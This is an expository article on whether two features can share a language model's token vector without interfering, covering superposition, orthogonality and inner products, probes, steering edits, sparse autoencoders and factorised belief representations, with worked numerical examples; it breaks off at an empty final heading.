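# Representational independence: whether two features can share a token's vector without interfering, and how this is tested

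## What it means for two features to share a vector

A language model keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each word or word fragment of a text, and that vector carries many properties of the text at once. Two of these properties are representationally independent, in the strictest sense, if a researcher can change one inside the network without changing the other or how the network uses it. Researchers also use weaker senses of the term, and two properties can be independent in one sense but not in another.

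A single token's vector has to hold many features. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, point out that a boat is a vehicle that floats and carries people, and that the word "boat" is English, lowercase and singular, starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". One continuation of the text may depend on the word's meaning and another on its spelling, so the same vector of a few thousand numbers has to encode both.

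### The token vector

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It then looks up each token's row of numbers, called the token embedding, in a large table. Training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network. In the two models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), whose weights anyone can download, the list has 201,088 tokens and each row has 2,880 numbers, so the table has about 579 million numbers.

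At this stage the vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about accounts. The model's layers then add context. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 of them. Each layer reads the vector, brings in information from other positions in the text through units called attention heads, and adds its result to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After layer ten, the token's vector is the embedding plus the outputs of the first ten layers, and each output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A layer can also write to directions in the vector that another layer does not read. An attention head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can add their results to the same vector without interfering.

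A feature is any property of the input that token vectors carry, such as the tense of a verb or the country a city lies in. In the simplest case, a feature has a direction, meaning that the vector moves along one straight line as the feature changes. Some features need more than one dimension. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists studies in which the days of the week lie on a circle, which requires a plane. A subspace is a line, a plane or a flat piece of higher dimension within the space of token vectors.

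The oldest case of deliberate sharing in these networks is between a word and its position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models. Its attention heads do not track word order by themselves, so the designers gave each position its own vector, built from sine and cosine waves of different lengths, and added it to the word's embedding. The position vector, the embedding and their sum each had 512 numbers. Position vectors learned by the network worked almost equally well.

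A sum does not normally reveal its parts, since 7 may be 3 + 4 or 5 + 2. The network can recover word and position only if the two vary along different directions. *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (2020) argued against adding them together at all. When an attention head multiplies two such sums, the product has four terms, and two of them mix the word at one place with the position of another. The same learned weights have to handle all four terms, although words and absolute positions have little to do with each other. The paper instead computed the word part and the position part with separate weights. *DeBERTa* (2020) went further and kept content and position in two vectors. The gpt-oss models use rotary position embeddings, which add nothing to the token's embedding and instead rotate the vectors that attention compares, each by an angle that depends on its position.

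In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) measured how far apart position and content are in trained networks. They split each token vector into a general mean, an average for its position, an average for the text it came from, and a remainder. In GPT-2, which adds learned position vectors, the position and text parts were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.04 to 0.05 (0 means a right angle, 1 the same direction). In Llama 2, a rotary model, the average was between 0.19 and 0.32. As Lee and colleagues note, random directions are also nearly orthogonal in a space of many dimensions. In the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. Training may therefore have kept position and content apart in GPT-2, or it may simply not have pushed them together.

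Besides measuring angles, researchers use probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read one feature from token vectors. An intervention changes the vector while the network runs, and the output shows what the later layers do with the change. Both are harder to interpret under superposition, where the network encodes more features than the vector has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. This overlap causes interference, which is the error one feature introduces when researchers read or change another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes superposition as a form of compression that does the least harm when features are rare or unimportant. To separate the overlapping features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each token vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

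### Two features and an interaction

The smallest case that shows the problem has two features with two values each. Let a be +1 for a sentence in the past tense and −1 for one in the present, let b be +1 for English and −1 for French, and let the token vector be

x = a u + b v + c(ab) w

where u, v and w are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and stands at right angles to the others. The first two terms are what each feature contributes by itself. The third is the interaction term. The product ab is +1 when a and b have the same sign and −1 when they differ, so this part of the vector depends on the combination and on neither feature alone. The number c sets its size.

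With c = 0 the third term vanishes, and the four kinds of sentence sit at the corners of a flat rectangle, which is a square here because u and v are equally long. This is a factorised representation: each feature has its own subspace, and the vector is the sum of the parts. The step from present to past is 2u in both languages. Analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing rely on this property because they apply the step between one pair of words to another pair. When Feucht and colleagues tried such sums in Llama-2-7b with the full token vectors, the nearest word was the right one 47% of the time. This rose to 80% when they first passed the vectors through the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings. Heads that copy exact tokens worked better for sums about spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. A rectangle can apparently exist in one part of the space even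 when the rest of the vector obscures it.

As c grows, two opposite corners rise above the plane and the other two sink below it. At c = 1 all four are equally far apart and form a regular tetrahedron, so past English is no closer to past French than to present French. This is a joint representation, in which every combination of values has its own position. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast, a tetrahedron against two line segments, for vectors that hold a network's beliefs about the hidden state of the process behind its data. It also counts the dimensions each form needs. Two features with two values each need three dimensions in joint form and two in factorised form, but ten such features need 1,023 and 10. The joint form preserves any link between the features that remains after the network has taken the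 observed tokens into account, while the factorised form discards it.

When the representation is between a rectangle and a tetrahedron, the step from present to past is 2u + 2cw in English and 2u − 2cw in French. The angle between these two steps measures how far the representation is from the rectangle toward the tetrahedron.

| c | Distance when one feature differs | Distance when both differ | Angle between the English and the French tense step |
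|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 0° |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 2.83 | 53° |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 90° |

A probe trained on all four kinds of sentence can read the tense along u without error, whatever the value of c. But a probe trained only on English learns the English step, u + cw, and its signal on French sentences is (1 − c²)/(1 + c²) times as strong as on English ones. This ratio is 0.6 at c = 0.5 and zero at c = 1, where the probe does no better than chance on French.

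Neuroscientists use the same test. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, explain it with red and blue circles and triangles. A linear reader that learned shape from red objects also works on blue ones if the neural responses to the four objects form a square, but not if they lie at random. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that did a rule-following task equally well. In one monkey, a linear reader could decode the rule while the cue was on the screen, but a reader trained under some conditions fell to chance under others. In the other monkey, the reader did work across conditions. So a feature can be readable from a population of neurons and still lack a direction that holds across conditions.

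Truth and negation make a good test case in language models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) puts each fact in four forms, affirmative or negated and true or false. It then takes the difference between the average true and the average false vector, once for affirmative sentences and once for negated ones. In the terms of the small model, with a for truth and b for negation, the sum of these two differences lies along u and their difference lies along w. The paper calls the direction along w the polarity direction. The name is slightly misleading, because this direction captures how negation changes the encoding of truth, whereas v marks whether a sentence contains a negation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, a single truth axis ranked a true statement above a false one about 94% of the time, and a full linear probe on the same vectors did so about 99% of the time, so the axis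 misses some of the information the probe can read. An interaction with negation could account for some of what is missing, but the two scores aren't enough to distinguish it from other explanations.

### Three senses of independence

The word "independent" can refer to the data, to the geometry or to the working of the network.

Statistical independence is a property of the data. Two features are independent when knowing the value of one gives no information about the other, as with the flips of two fair coins. A city's country and main language are not independent, since the main language of a city in Brazil is almost certainly Portuguese.

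Orthogonality is a geometric property. The directions u and v in the small model are orthogonal, so moving a vector along u does not change the value read along v.

Independence under intervention is a property of how the network behaves when it runs. Two features are independent in this sense if changing one in the token's vector doesn't alter the other's effect on the output. For example, if a researcher changes the tense in the vector from past to present, the model continues in the present tense and still writes in English.

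None of these guarantees another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence on how statistical independence in the data relates to the angles between features. The experimenters trained very small networks to compress features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. In two dimensions, five statistically independent features that were seldom active settled at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees from their neighbours, so they overlapped. When the experimenters instead linked features in pairs that were always active together, the members of each pair came out at right angles, despite being statistically dependent.

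Correlation does not always have that effect either. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks on twelve features whose correlations formed a ring, like those of the months. When the networks had few dimensions, the features lay on a circle and each overlapped its neighbours. With twelve dimensions and the same correlations, each feature had its own orthogonal direction.

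Editing one feature can change the effect of another even when their directions are at right angles and the features are independent in the data. The gpt-oss models divide the token vector by the root mean square of its entries before every attention block and every feed-forward block. In the small model with c = 0, let two fair coins set a and b, and suppose both come up +1. If a researcher then triples the tense part of the vector to make the sentence more firmly past, the language part along v stays the same, but the length of the whole vector grows from √2 to √10. After the rescaling, the next block receives the language part at 45% of its former strength. The effect is smaller in a real token vector, which has many other parts, and an edit that only flips the sign of a avoids it because the length does not change.

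The converse implications also fail. Suppose that nearly all the English sentences in a collection are in the past tense and nearly all the French ones are in the present. A network could still encode language and tense with c = 0 and use each separately in its later layers, so changing the tense would leave the language unchanged despite the correlation. This kind of independence does not require orthogonal vectors either. Elhage and colleagues (2022) observe that applying a linear map to word embeddings and undoing it in the weights that follow gives an identical model. If the map puts v at 60 degrees to u, every edit, carried through the map, has the same effect as before, even though the vectors are no longer orthogonal.

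### Probes and edits that depend on a second feature

Hidden dependence matters because people use probes and edits in settings where they have not tested them. In the tetrahedron, the tense probe trained on English fails on French, but no one could tell this from its perfect scores on English. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) treats a concept's direction as the sum of a shared part and a part tied to one environment, much like u and ±cw. In one of its harder tests, with the relation between concept and environment reversed, the best method that used a single direction scored 95.8%, while every version that learned the two parts separately scored above 99%. The gap in accuracy is modest, but the single-direction method made errors more than four times as often.

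An edit can produce a larger error than a probe. If someone measures the difference between past and present in English and subtracts it from the vector for a past French sentence, the result is 4c away from the true vector for present French. At c = 1 the error is 4, which is larger than the original distance of 2.83 between the two French sentences.

Features can also interfere when their directions overlap. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) holds that changing one of several features that compete for the same directions inevitably perturbs the others, and *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) finds that edits come closer to their intended result when learned directions overlap less. Published scores for single features can miss this interference. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) object that researchers usually evaluate features one at a time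 and assume, without saying so, that they are independent. When they scored several concepts together, including sentiment, voice and tense, most learned features responded to only one concept, but steering with one feature (raising its value to change the output) often affected many concepts.

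## When two features can be read and changed without interference

Even when two features' directions overlap, a network can read both without error and a researcher can change one without disturbing the other, as long as whatever reads the vector corrects for the overlap. How much interference the overlap causes depends on the noise in the vector, how many features are active at once, and whether the overlapping features ever occur together.

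### Two overlapping directions

Take tense (a) and language (b) again, coded +1 and −1 as before. This time there is no interaction term, but the two directions overlap:

u = (1, 0), v = (0.6, 0.8), x = a u + b v = (a + 0.6b, 0.8b)

Both directions have length one, and they are about 53 degrees apart. Reading a feature linearly means taking the dot product of the token vector with a fixed vector, which I will call a reader. A linear probe learns a reader, and the weights of a network's next layer contain thousands.

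Using u itself as the reader for tense gives u·x = a + 0.6b. A past English sentence scores 1.6 and a past French one 0.4. Both scores have the correct sign, but their strength is 0.6 too high for English and 0.6 too low for French. The reader r = (1, −0.75) removes this error because it is perpendicular to v, so language doesn't affect its score, and r·x = (a + 0.6b) − 0.75 × 0.8b = a. Similarly, the reader (0, 1.25) is perpendicular to u and gives exactly b, the value for language.

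The correction makes the reading more sensitive to noise. Since r has length 1.25, random noise of equal strength in every direction enters the reading 1.25 times as strongly as it would with u. In general the factor is 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two feature directions. It is 1 at a right angle, 5.8 at 10 degrees, and grows without limit as the angle approaches zero. If the noise in each dimension has standard deviation σ, the mean squared error is 0.36 + σ² with u and 1.56σ² with r, so r has the lower error only when σ is below 0.8. When a and b are independent, a probe fitted by least squares to noisy vectors points between u and r.

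Exact reading therefore requires the features' directions to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, but they don't have to be at right angles. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap but whose readers recover both perfectly. Their condition is that a feature's direction must be nearly orthogonal to the readers of the other features, though it can be at almost any angle to those features' directions.

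Garg and colleagues also show that features can be read separately even when their directions are far from orthogonal. Their construction uses nearly orthogonal unit vectors: one vector cᵢ for each feature i, plus two shared vectors, p and q. Feature i is represented by cᵢ + 3p and read with cᵢ + 3q. Any two features' directions have a cosine of about 0.9 because they share 3p, and each reader is about 84 degrees away from the direction it reads. Yet a reader's dot product is close to 1 with its own feature's direction and close to 0 with any other feature's. Each reader has a length of about 3.2, so it amplifies noise by that factor. Garg and colleagues prove that this arrangement is impossible if all directions and readers must have length one. Under that constraint, as the permitted error shrinks, each reader has to line up with its own feature's direction, and the directions of different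 features have to become orthogonal.

### Changing one feature

Suppose a researcher wants to remove tense from the vector x and keep language. The usual method is orthogonal projection, which subtracts the part of x that lies along u. This leaves (0, 0.8b). The reader u now gives zero, as intended, but the corrected reader r gives −0.75 × 0.8b = −0.6b. A later layer that used r would get a tense value that depends on the language, when it should get zero.

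An oblique projection avoids this by reading the tense with r and subtracting that amount of u, which removes the term a u and leaves b v. The corrected reader r then gives zero, but a layer that reads tense with u still gets 0.6b.

| Vector | Tense read with u | Tense read with r | Language read with (0, 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, a u + b v | a + 0.6b | a | b |
| After orthogonal projection, (0, 0.8b) | 0 | −0.6b | b |
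| After oblique projection, b v | 0.6b | 0 | b |

No edit can make both tense readers, u and r, give zero and also keep the language, because the only vector in this plane that gives zero on both is the zero vector, which holds no language information. So whether an edit has removed a feature depends on which reader the network applies next, and the geometry of the feature directions does not determine that. Some erasure methods choose, from the projections that hide a feature, the one that changes the vectors least on average, but this criterion does not determine which reader the network uses either.

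The best vector for reading a feature is also the right one for adding it only when the features' directions are orthogonal. Adding a multiple of u makes the sentence more firmly past and leaves the exact language reading unchanged, since (0, 1.25)·u = 0. But people often steer along a probe's weight vector instead. If the probe has learned r, adding r raises the tense reading by 1.56 but also lowers the language reading by 0.94, which is almost enough to cancel English. Sparse autoencoders have separate vectors for reading a feature (the encoder) and adding it (the decoder). Garg and colleagues note that this has led to confusion about which is the feature's true direction, and on their account a feature has both.

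### What makes two directions orthogonal

Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero. The dot product is one of many inner products, all of the form xᵀMy, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Let M have the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Then uᵀMv = 0, and u and v still have length one, so the two overlapping directions are at right angles under this inner product. Multiplying u by M gives (1, −0.75), which is the corrected reader, so correcting the readers and changing the inner product are the same operation.

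Training does not determine which inner product to use. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) start from how a model predicts the next token. The model takes the dot product of λ, the last layer's vector for the context, with an output vector γ for each token in the vocabulary, then converts these products into probabilities. As with the word embeddings earlier, an invertible linear map applied to every γ can be undone in every λ, which changes the angles but not the predictions or the training loss. The cosine between two directions may therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

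Any such change preserves linear independence, but only rotations and reflections, possibly with a uniform rescaling, preserve orthogonality. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more generally that the claim that models represent concepts linearly is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. The ordinary dot product may still be meaningful in practice. According to *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, gradient descent is biased in a way that can make independent concepts nearly orthogonal under this dot product, even though the training objective does not require it.

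Park and colleagues choose an inner product under which all causally separable concepts are orthogonal, and call it a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender (male or female) and language (English or French) are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot be changed in both ways at once.

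To find one without listing every concept, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, with each token counted once. Learning that a randomly drawn word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This may fail in running text, where French passages could well be about men more often, and a probe trained on such text could absorb the correlation. Under the assumption, they arrive at the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors. (The derivation leaves one free number per dimension, and they set all of these to one for lack of a principle to choose them.)

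The small example shows why the inverse covariance works. If two fair coins set a and b, the inverse of the covariance matrix of x is the M given above. If a and b had a correlation of 0.5, the inverse covariance would put u and v at 120 degrees. So this inner product turns correlations in the chosen collection into angles, and two features are at right angles only if they are uncorrelated in that collection.

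Park and colleagues tested the idea on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender, capitalisation and four pairs of languages. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of word pairs such as "king" and "queen". For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the individual differences aligned with the average much better than differences between random words did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. The researchers used this inner product to turn the gender direction into a steering vector, which they added to the vector for the context "Long live the". "Queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and in similar contexts the odds of a capital letter hardly changed.

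### Two objections to the causal inner product

The survey by Lee and colleagues collects two objections to this work. One, which also applied to position and content in GPT-2, is that random vectors are nearly orthogonal too. The survey draws on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which applied the same inner product to concepts that should not be orthogonal. Words for joy spread around zero on the sadness axis, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. Made-up categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", looked as orthogonal as real ones, and so did categories in a model with random, untrained output vectors. The critique attributes this to the covariance correction, which pushes the vocabulary's vectors as far apart as the number of dimensions allows. With at least as many dimensions as tokens, the correction could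 make all the vectors exactly orthogonal, whatever the tokens meant.

The 27 concepts were not all orthogonal, and the exceptions could be evidence that the geometry is meaningful. Verb forms overlapped with verb forms and language pairs with language pairs, which random vectors would not do. But some of this overlap could come from shared words. The steps from "walk" to "walking" and from "walk" to "walked" both subtract the vector for "walk", so they have a cosine of 0.5 even if the three word vectors are orthogonal and equally long. Shared words are a less likely explanation for the overlap between capitalisation and some of the language pairs. Park and colleagues suggest that it reflects different spelling rules, as German capitalises all nouns. I find this overlap a better sign of meaningful geometry than the many values near zero. Values near zero call for the same caution in later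 uses of the method. For example, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats them as a sign that concepts from different languages are approximately separable.

The objection does not show that the features interfere. If two directions are nearly orthogonal by chance, an edit along one still barely affects a reading along the other. An accidental right angle therefore works as well as a learned one for someone who only wants to change gender without changing capitalisation. The objection does undermine inferences from a right angle to how the features are related in meaning, or to what the model has learned.

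The survey's other objection is that the theory covers only the last layer. There, one multiplication separates the token vector from the output, so the effect of an added vector on the preference for "King" over "king" follows directly from the inner products. The steering result is thus close to a second calculation of the same angles. In earlier layers the vector still passes through attention heads, rescaling and nonlinear units, and no theorem in the paper covers what these steps do to a separable concept. Park and colleagues leave the middle layers to future work, which is a serious limit because researchers do most of their probing and steering there.

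Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, add that pairs of single tokens cannot define many of the concepts people care about. For example, no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Word pairs are also ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards as well as in gender. Their method takes the differences between the internal vectors for contrasting prompts, scales them to equal length and sums them. It works at any layer, but the scaling still requires a choice of inner product, and they try both the ordinary length and one based on the covariance.

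### Orthogonal readings can still be dependent

Even with the inner product settled, a right angle between two readers does not make their readings statistically independent. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, study how far an image classifier's output depends on concepts such as "stripes". They prove that a linear classifier's output can depend on a concept even when its weights are orthogonal to that concept.

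Their counterexample is a vector drawn at random from the surface of a sphere of radius one. Its coordinates are readings along orthogonal axes, but their squares must sum to one. If the first coordinate is 0.9, the second must lie between −0.44 and 0.44. The two are uncorrelated, since the second is equally likely to be positive or negative, but knowing one narrows the range of the other.

This applies to language models that rescale the token vector before each block, as the gpt-oss models do. The effect is usually tiny when the vector has many dimensions. On a sphere in d dimensions, the squares of two coordinates have a correlation of −1/(d − 1), which is −0.5 for d = 3 and about −0.0002 for d = 4,096. The effect is large when a few features account for most of the vector's length, as in the earlier example, where tripling the tense part weakened the language part.

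Two readings can also be independent when their readers are not at right angles. The corrected readers for tense and language, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), are 127 degrees apart, but their readings are a and b, which are independent when each is set by a separate flip of a fair coin. Teneggi and Sulam also construct such a case on the sphere, for any space of three or more dimensions. Finding out whether two readings are independent therefore requires testing them on data.

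### How many features fit

Two features in two dimensions can each be read exactly if their directions do not lie on one line. Under superposition, there are more feature directions than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be linearly independent and the features cannot all be read exactly. The amount of interference then depends on how many features are active at once.

Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, or about 0.016. Suppose that 100 features are active on a token, each with strength 1, and that each feature's own direction serves as its reader. Each of the other active features adds about ±0.016 to a reading. Because the signs are random, these contributions partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about √100/64, or 0.16. A reading that should be 1 or 0 is therefore usually close to the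 correct value.

Errors still occur when the number of possible features is large. If a reading above 0.5 counts as active and 100 features are active, an inactive feature passes this threshold by chance about 0.07% of the time. With a million inactive features, that means nearly 700 false detections per token, several times the number of active features. With only 45 active features, the expected number of false detections falls to about one. The number of possible features can therefore be very large as long as few are active at once.

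Garg and colleagues proved general bounds for this and separated two claims that people had often treated as one. Linear representation means the token vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Linear accessibility means a linear reader can recover every value to within a fixed error. Let m be the number of possible features and k the largest number active at once. Earlier results in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals with few nonzero entries from few measurements, show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if the reader can be nonlinear. For linear readers, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough and that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

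The k² comes from the worst case. In the example with 100 active features, the overlaps in an unlucky set could all have the same sign and add up to 100/64, or about 1.6, which is more than the signal. To rule this out for every possible set, each overlap has to be smaller than the permitted error divided by k. Random overlaps shrink only as 1/√d, so the number of dimensions has to grow as k².

The lower bound shows that no other arrangement of the features does much better. The responses of every reader to every feature form a table with m rows and m columns. Its diagonal entries must be near one, and its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, cannot exceed d. A large table with such a diagonal and low rank must have sizeable entries off the diagonal. By a result from graph theory, some reader has at least 2k of these entries, so at least k of them have the same sign. An input with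 just those k features active pushes the reading past the permitted error. Adding a threshold or another increasing function after the linear reader does not change the bound in any important way.

The worst-case construction uses more dimensions than an ordinary token needs. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, argues that for any given set of active features, random directions work with high probability once d is about k log m. For a million features with 100 active, a permitted error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula in Vompa's proof gives about 15,000 dimensions, while the formula behind the worst-case construction gives about 2.6 million. Both numbers are sufficient but not minimal, and the rough calculation above suggests that 9,000 dimensions would already reduce false detections to about one per token.

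These results show that interference from hundreds of thousands of unrelated features can be small enough to ignore in most readings. They don't show that it is small in a given model, because the directions and combinations of real features aren't random. The features active on one token usually belong to one topic. If related features also have related directions, their overlaps add up instead of cancelling, which brings typical interference closer to the worst case. That makes rare combinations a particular risk. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", which a network has to represent even though "Christmas" usually occurs with "December".

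### Overlap between features that never meet

The cosine between two features' directions measures how much they overlap, but not how often the features occur together. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) define the effective interference between two features as the product of three numbers: the overlap of their directions, the share of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their strengths on those inputs.

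If two features have an overlap of 0.6 and are active together on one input in a thousand, with an average product of 4 on those inputs, their effective interference is 0.0024. Another pair might have an overlap of only 0.1 but be active together on a fifth of inputs, with an average product of 1. Its effective interference is 0.02, about eight times as large. Two features that are never active together have zero effective interference, even if their directions nearly coincide.

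To see what this zero means in the two-direction example, let a and b be features that are either absent (0) or present (1), such as a chess opening and a knitting pattern, and suppose that no text has both. When a is present, b is zero, so u·x is exactly 1 and the overlap does not distort the reading. When only b is present, u·x is 0.6, which is a false signal, but a threshold between 0.6 and 1 removes it. Neural networks and sparse autoencoders have such thresholds. Overlap between features that never occur together is therefore harmless if the readout has a suitable threshold, though a purely linear readout would still respond to the wrong feature.

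Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on vectors from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each had a dictionary of 16,384 directions, about 40 of which were active on a token. During training, the squared overlap across the whole dictionary rose, while the squared effective interference fell from its peak. Directions that were often active together had separated, while the others overlapped more. This agrees with their analysis of the simplest design, in which the same unit vector serves as a feature's reader and its direction. In that design, a small training step on an input where two overlapping features are both active turns their directions toward a right angle. Inputs where the two are not both active do not have this effect.

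The result changed when the autoencoder had separate vectors for reading and writing. Pairs of features that were often active together kept overlapping decoder directions, but each feature's encoder vector was nearly orthogonal to the other's decoder direction. Training had found the corrected reader from the worked example. Interactions between features, ignoring sign, equaled 40% to 50% of the energy (the mean squared length) of the reconstructed vectors, so active features can overlap a lot and still be read fairly cleanly.

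Costa and Tolooshams state that the measure has limits. It describes the features an autoencoder has learned, which may not be those the language model uses, and it does not measure behaviour. It also depends on how features occur in the data, and an intervention can combine features that never occurred together there. For example, if someone adds the chess feature to a text about knitting, u·x gives 1.6 where it should give 1. Zero effective interference on ordinary text therefore does not predict that steering will avoid interference.

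### Incidental and structural overlap

Some overlap is a side effect of compression, and some represents a relation between the features. *Spectral Superposition* calls the first kind incidental and gives "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" as an example. The two topics rarely appear in the same text, so a network can use the same dimensions for both and tell them apart by context. The paper calls the second kind structural interference. The days of the week overlap in this way, since their positions on the circle show that Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday. Giving each day its own orthogonal direction would remove the interference but also lose the order of the week.

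The paper illustrates the structural kind with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to it. Features within a game overlap strongly, with cosines of −0.5 for the hand game and −1 for the coin. Features from different games don't overlap, so changing the state of the coin does not affect the hand game. The two games are independent even though none of the five features is independent of all the others. In such cases it makes more sense to ask whether two subspaces interfere than whether two directions do.

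To find such groups without knowing them in advance, the paper multiplies the matrix of feature directions by its own transpose and examines the eigenspaces of the product. Within each eigenspace, the product stretches every vector by the same factor. In the example, the factor is 1.5 in the plane of the hand game and 2 along the coin's axis, so the method separates the two games. Features in different eigenspaces do not interact. Features that do not interact can still share an eigenspace, because two unrelated groups can have the same factor by coincidence. If the heads and tails vectors were about 13% shorter, the factor would be 1.5 for both games, and the method could not separate them.

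The two kinds of overlap differ in whether the network uses the relation between the features. If later layers compute "two days after Monday" by moving around the circle of days, the overlap between the days is part of that computation, and an edit that removed it would change the answer. Co-occurrence does not distinguish the two kinds. A token that names Monday does not also name Tuesday, so the effective interference between the two days can be as low as between marine biology and abstract algebra.

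## Why training might keep features apart

A network can store two features so that they don't interfere, but the geometry doesn't guarantee that training will find such an arrangement. Researchers have proposed four reasons why it might: the task of predicting text, the need to handle new combinations of familiar features, pressure to keep activity low, and the combined effect of gradient descent and the linear way a transformer's components read its vectors. These explanations rest on different assumptions and lead to different predictions for correlated features.

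### Predicting with separate beliefs

Shai and colleagues start from what a network must track to predict the next token. They assume that several hidden factors generate the text. Each factor is in one of a few states, changes state over time and influences the tokens. Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the states, so the best predictor keeps a probability for each possible combination of states. This list of probabilities is its belief. Two contexts that lead to the same belief also lead to the same predictions, so the token vector only has to hold the belief.

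A text that can switch between two tenses and between two languages has two factors with two states each. A joint belief gives a probability to each of the four combinations, and since these add up to one, three numbers determine them. If the belief factorises into the product of separate beliefs about tense and language, two numbers are enough. For example, if the past tense has a probability of 0.8 and English 0.3, past-tense English has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the other three combinations are calculated in the same way. In general, if factor n has dₙ states, the joint form needs the product of all the dₙ, minus one, while the factorised form needs only the sum of the terms (dₙ − 1). For five factors with three states each, that is 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers against 5 × 2 = 10.

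The saving is free only if the belief remains a product as tokens arrive. Write a product belief as η₁ ⊗ η₂, where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other. Each token changes the belief through a matrix T, which combines the evidence in the token with the chance that the factors change state. If T is itself a product T₁ ⊗ T₂ for every token, then

(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = η₁T₁ ⊗ η₂T₂

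and, after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, the new belief is again a product. Shai and colleagues call such factors conditionally independent. Given the token, a predictor can update its belief about each factor without consulting the other.

Two features can be correlated in the data and still be conditionally independent given the tokens. Suppose that English texts tend to stay in the past tense and French texts tend to switch to the present, so that language and tense are correlated. If every token shows its language, it also identifies which rule applies to the tense, and the predictor can update its belief about tense separately. This is exact only if the starting belief is a product of a belief about language and a belief about tense, although repeated updates generally bring other starting beliefs closer to a product.

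Independent factors can also become linked in the belief. Suppose two fair coins set the tense and language of a text. Half of all tokens show both correctly, and the other half are noise, picked at random from the four possible tokens. After the token for past English, the correct probability of past English is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, and each other combination has 0.125. The past tense and English each have a probability of 0.75, but their product is 0.5625 rather than 0.625, so they are no longer independent. If the text turns out to be in the present tense, the token must have been noise, and the probability of English falls back to 0.5. If the text is in the past tense, the probability of English rises to 0.83. A predictor that stored only the two separate probabilities would keep English at 0.75 in both cases. Noise that affected the tense and language signals separately would not create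 this link, because the probability of the evidence would still be the product of one term for tense and one for language.

Ordinary words can have the same effect. The verb "lit" is past tense in English ("she lit the lamp") and present tense in French ("elle lit", she reads). Someone who sees only this word can rule out present English and past French. Past and present remain equally likely, as do English and French, so a factorised belief would lose all of this information. In the small model from the start, with a for tense and b for language, ab is +1 in both remaining cases, so the information lies entirely along w, the direction of the interaction term. For any two binary factors, the information that a factorised belief discards always lies along this direction.

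The theorem shows that factorising loses nothing under these conditions, but not that training will produce a factorised form. Shai and colleagues hypothesised that training favours it, and their experiments with small transformers largely supported this. The argument also gives a number of dimensions without requiring the factors' subspaces to be orthogonal. Their map makes them orthogonal, but a skewed version would hold the same information in as many dimensions. One drawback of the factorised form is that a linear reader can't extract the probability of a combination from it. That takes a multiplication, which a later nonlinear layer has to perform.

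### Recognising new combinations

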